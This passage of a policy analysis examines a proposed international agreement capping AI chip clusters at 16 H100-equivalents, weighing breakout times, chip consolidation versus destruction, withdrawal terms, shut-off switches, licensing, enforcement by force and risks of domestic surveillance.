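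### Models that already exist

The cap would not stop people from using models they already have. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of fast memory, so a cluster just within MIRI's cap could hold one of these models. Eight H100s have only 0.64 terabytes, so their owner would have to compress the model first. The book's lower limit might therefore matter more for running models than for training them, but only for chips with as little memory as the H100. Eight H200s are no faster than eight H100s on paper, but they have 1.1 terabytes, enough to hold the model uncompressed.

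Developers can also improve an existing model with much less computing than it took to train. A commenter on the MIRI post noted that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 41 on the Artificial Analysis index when it answered directly and 50 when it reasoned first. DeepSeek made R1 by training its V3 model to reason. Scher and colleagues' rounded estimates of the training compute for V3 and R1 differ by about 10^24 FLOP, ten times their proposed limit on post-training, although the true difference may be smaller. If the estimates are roughly right, the limit would have blocked a project like R1, and 16 H100s would have needed up to two years for it.

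That protection may already be weaker. Epoch AI says developers publish too little about post-training for anyone to estimate how quickly the compute it requires is falling. People can also get more from a model by writing better prompts, without further training, and the November agreement leaves prompting out of its definition of frontier methods.

A cluster at the cap could run only one or two copies of the largest open models, so it would benefit less than a large cluster from using extra computing on each question. Barnett thinks dangerous amounts of such computing might be possible only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring.

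The cap would fail if a model were dangerous even when run on a few chips. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train a frontier model, but anyone with its weights can run it on a small cluster. Governments would then have to monitor clusters well below 16 H100-equivalents. A promise to delete the model wouldn't reassure other countries, because training leaves copies on many chips and in saved versions, and nobody knows how to prove that all of them have been deleted.

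Barnett therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains such a model. His plan would let people keep running existing systems because he doesn't consider them catastrophically dangerous. But his definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes models that could substantially help develop a dangerous successor, or that someone could modify to do so. He also says AI companies are racing to automate their own research. If one of them has already released the weights of a model that fits his definition, a cap of 16 H100-equivalents is too high.

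## Whether gathering the chips makes a breakout easier or harder

The 16-chip cap restrains people outside the declared data centers. But most of the world's AI computing power would be inside them, where the main danger is a government that stops obeying the agreement. Scher and colleagues define a breakout as an attempt to build superintelligence before anyone can stop it, and the breakout time as how long the attempt would take to succeed. They admit that their methods for catching secret violations wouldn't prevent open ones, for which they rely on export controls, sanctions and, in the end, force.

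They argue that gathering the chips makes these responses more effective. Other governments can watch and, if necessary, disable known sites more easily than thousands of scattered ones. A government has less reason to start a project if it expects its rivals to disable its hardware before the project succeeds, an effect strategists call deterrence by denial.

The opposing argument is that the same sites are ready-made training clusters. A government that expelled the inspectors and took over a data center would already have chips, power, cooling and technicians. MIRI's own assumptions about speed give very short training times:

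| Training run | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 1 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold | 2.8 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10^26 FLOP | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's | 58 days | 6 days |
| 5 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.6 years | 58 days |

These times are for finishing a training run, and no one knows how large a run would produce a superintelligence. Companies have already trained many models above 10^24 FLOP without a catastrophe, so crossing the Strict Threshold isn't itself a breakout. A government might need a much larger run and better methods, and the research ban is meant to keep it from getting those methods. But it might save time by starting from an existing model.

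### How much gathering changes

The largest data centers would mostly stay where they are. Clusters of 16 to 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move, and they hold between 6% and 33% of the computing power on the illustrative curves used earlier for the search. A government could already seize the rest from Amazon or Google without a treaty. Gathering the chips would also give it some older, mismatched servers and a complete list of where they all are.

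The agreement also gives that list to its rivals and puts their inspectors in the buildings. Whether this helps depends on a comparison of two periods:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time to prepare the site + time to train

Gathering the chips shortens the time before others notice a breakout. If a government expelled the inspectors from a declared site, others would know within hours, whereas a hidden cluster might finish its work unnoticed. Gathering therefore probably makes a breakout harder than it would be if the chips were left unmonitored.

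Reaching a decision could take longer. When one country questions another's conduct, the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues chose five days, half the limit in the Chemical Weapons Convention, hoping that governments would wait for a ruling before acting. Even if the council then approved an inspection immediately, the host would have another 24 hours to admit the inspectors. In those six days, 100,000 H100-equivalents could do about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, 50 times the Strict Threshold. Governments could skip these steps in an emergency, but they would have less evidence to act on.

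Inspectors could lengthen the second period by replacing fast connections between servers with slow ones. A government that seized the site would then need fast switches and cables to rewire it before a large training run. The delay would be longer if that equipment were in another country. Neither draft requires that, although both let the international body restrict connections between chips.

The warning time would also differ between the two leading countries. Epoch AI's figures suggest that the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. China would therefore have to accept that an American breakout could be much faster than its own. Neither draft limits a country's total stock of monitored chips, whereas START I gave the United States and the Soviet Union the same limit of 6,000 deployed warheads.

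### Why MIRI would keep the chips

Scher and colleagues concede that the existence of AI chips might make the breakout time too short. They say a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled both the chips and the industry that makes them. Similarly, according to a reply in the discussion of *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI's research agenda, dangerous work without advanced chips would take a long time and be very easy to detect.

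Still, Scher and colleagues doubt that the extra time gained by destroying the chips is clearly worth losing today's AI services. Destruction would also remove a reason to join the agreement, which is that members can keep their chips under supervision while other countries risk losing theirs. They expect good monitoring and a firm willingness to enforce the rules to be enough, but acknowledge that they may not have struck the best balance.

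The decade is a rough figure, and Scher and colleagues don't show how they reached it. There seem to be no independent estimates of the breakout time under either policy. The figure also depends on dismantling the factories. In the year to mid-2026, the industry added about 100,000 H100-equivalents every two days, so destroying only the existing chips would delay a breakout very little. Factories that went on making phone processors could return to AI chips much sooner than a country could build new factories. A policy meant to make a breakout take a decade would therefore have to dismantle those factories too, which would disrupt far more than AI.

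Destroying the chips would also make any hidden ones more valuable. A government that had kept 10,000 of them would face rivals with no comparable hardware. If the chips were monitored instead, those rivals could resume their own work, though this may not reassure anyone who thinks the race itself is deadly. MIRI acknowledges that if one country rushed to build superintelligence, others with computing hardware might abandon the agreement and do the same unless they were sure they could stop it.

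One compromise is to keep some chips and destroy the rest, but the remaining stock would have to be tiny to give much warning of a breakout. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. To give the same warning before a country could finish a training run the size of Grok 4's, the country could keep only about 16,000 H100-equivalents. The United States has more than a thousand times as many. If the run were ten times larger, the limit would be 160,000, still less than 1% of the American stock. Any country that keeps enough chips to serve hundreds of millions of users will probably also have enough for a fast breakout, so the chip agreement has to rely on other safeguards.

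### Safeguards in the drafts and safeguards left as options

The November agreement and the draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* have the same rules on withdrawal and force but differ on production and remote shut-off.

| Safeguard | November agreement | Book's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months' notice of withdrawal, with removal or disablement of clusters | Required | Required |
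| Limits on annual chip production | The council may impose them | Not in the text |
| Remote shut-off by the council | A permitted verification method | Not in the text |
| Shut-off switches that the United States and China hold over each other's clusters | Option in the notes | Not in the text |
| Chip licenses that need several countries' approval | Option in the notes | Not in the text |
| Chips held in third countries | Option in the notes | Not in the text |
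| Force as a last resort | Permitted | Permitted |

A country may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. During the notice period, it must help inspectors ensure that it can't build dangerous AI afterward. It must also send its covered clusters and chipmaking equipment to a place the council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. The Outer Space Treaty also requires a year's notice and the Chemical Weapons Convention 90 days, but Scher and colleagues found no ready precedent for requiring a country to give up so much when it leaves.

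These terms would work on a government that wanted to leave lawfully, but one planning a breakout could ignore them, or give notice and then stop cooperating. In a full year, 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete six training runs the size of Grok 4's. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons program despite sanctions. The terms could also discourage countries from joining. To leave, the United States would have to give up most of the world's AI computing power and the equipment in its advanced chip factories. As a council member, it could presumably also veto any proposed destination for its chips, and then the only lawful choice would be to disable them.

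Production limits are meant to prevent stockpiling, but they work slowly, and the chips already installed are more than enough for a large run. The limits would matter most after many years, once old chips had failed and the council had refused to replace all of them.

If the United States and China held shut-off switches over each other's clusters, either country could act much faster and without the council's agreement. However, a government preparing a breakout could remove the switches from its own clusters and then shut down its rival's. Each country might come to fear that it would lose its chips if it waited. A hacker or a false alarm could also trigger the switches when neither government wanted to cheat.

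Licenses that expire are safer in this respect, because if a country left the agreement, the others would refuse to renew its licenses and its chips would stop. A breakout could then last no longer than the time between renewals. With monthly licenses, 100,000 H100-equivalents could do about half of Grok 4's training before they stopped, and with weekly ones about an eighth. But the notes apply this idea to new chips with built-in locks, so it wouldn't cover today's stock, and the locks would have to withstand a government that has the chips. A country could also threaten to withhold approval in an unrelated dispute, such as one over trade or Taiwan.

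Holding important AI infrastructure in third countries would put it out of its owner's immediate reach. If the owner withdrew from the agreement, the host could confiscate or destroy it. This seems the most direct answer to the seizure problem, but the host would have to be willing to defy a superpower, and it could seize the chips for itself. It would also need enough electricity to run them. Three million H100s, equal in total speed to a tenth of the world's AI chips, would draw about four gigawatts. Neither the United States nor China would be likely to send its military computers abroad.

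Leaving out these three options may make the agreement easier to sign, but it also leaves force as the main response to a fast breakout.

### Force as a last resort

Article XII lets any member act against a country or group if there is credible evidence that it is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. Possible actions include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes. Outside emergencies, members should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. An attack must be proportionate and stop when the threat ends, and the attacker must publicly explain the purpose of the attack. Countries that never joined, or that have left, could be targets too.

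MIRI presents the agreement as a way to avoid war. Governments that understood the danger might attack a rival's project anyway, so inspections, a procedure for disputes and orderly withdrawal would give them alternatives. Scher also discusses sanctions and the destruction of infrastructure in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*

Gathering the chips should make an attack more precise. Scher and colleagues expect that governments could shut down data centers without much collateral damage, so they don't require operators to move the facilities away from cities. A precise attack could still be dangerous. Their precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, but unlike Iran, the United States and China have nuclear weapons with which to respond. An attacker would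 also have to hit dozens of large American data centers.

Members would promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression and not to retaliate. A nuclear power under attack would probably dispute that the attack was justified. The council would review the attack afterward, but under the consensus rule either the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. The threat of force is therefore more believable against a smaller country than against the United States or China, whose chips matter most.

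### What a government could do with the chips at home

A government might also turn the gathered chips against its own citizens. Scher and colleagues accept that it could abuse centralized hardware, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers, but they argue that the present course is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control the world's most powerful technology, with very little public oversight. A halt would give countries time to create better institutions before anyone built one.

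This reply is aimed partly at readers who doubt that superintelligence would kill everyone, since MIRI doesn't expect anyone to control it if companies build it with present methods. It is a reasonable argument against an unrestricted race, but it is less helpful for choosing between MIRI's plan and milder ones, such as built-in controls or laws on large training runs. Those might also slow the race while leaving more of the hardware with its owners.

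Five American companies already hold most of the world's AI computing power, so gathering the chips would be a greater change for universities and small firms, whose servers would move to sites the government could close. The hardware they could keep below the cap would be too little to serve millions of people.

The inspections would do little to prevent abuse, because they are designed to detect prohibited AI work. A government could take over a declared data center and use existing models to read its citizens' messages without breaking the training limits. The whistleblower protections cover violations of the agreement and other activities that seriously risk human extinction, so an engineer who exposed such surveillance would apparently not be protected.

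Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards, but they leave domestic limits on surveillance largely to each government. MIRI's governance team has since published posts on secret projects and on countries outside the agreement, but none of the titles on its blog through September 2026 mentions authoritarianism. Control by several countries would be a weak safeguard if the United States and China each preferred not to criticize what the other did at home.
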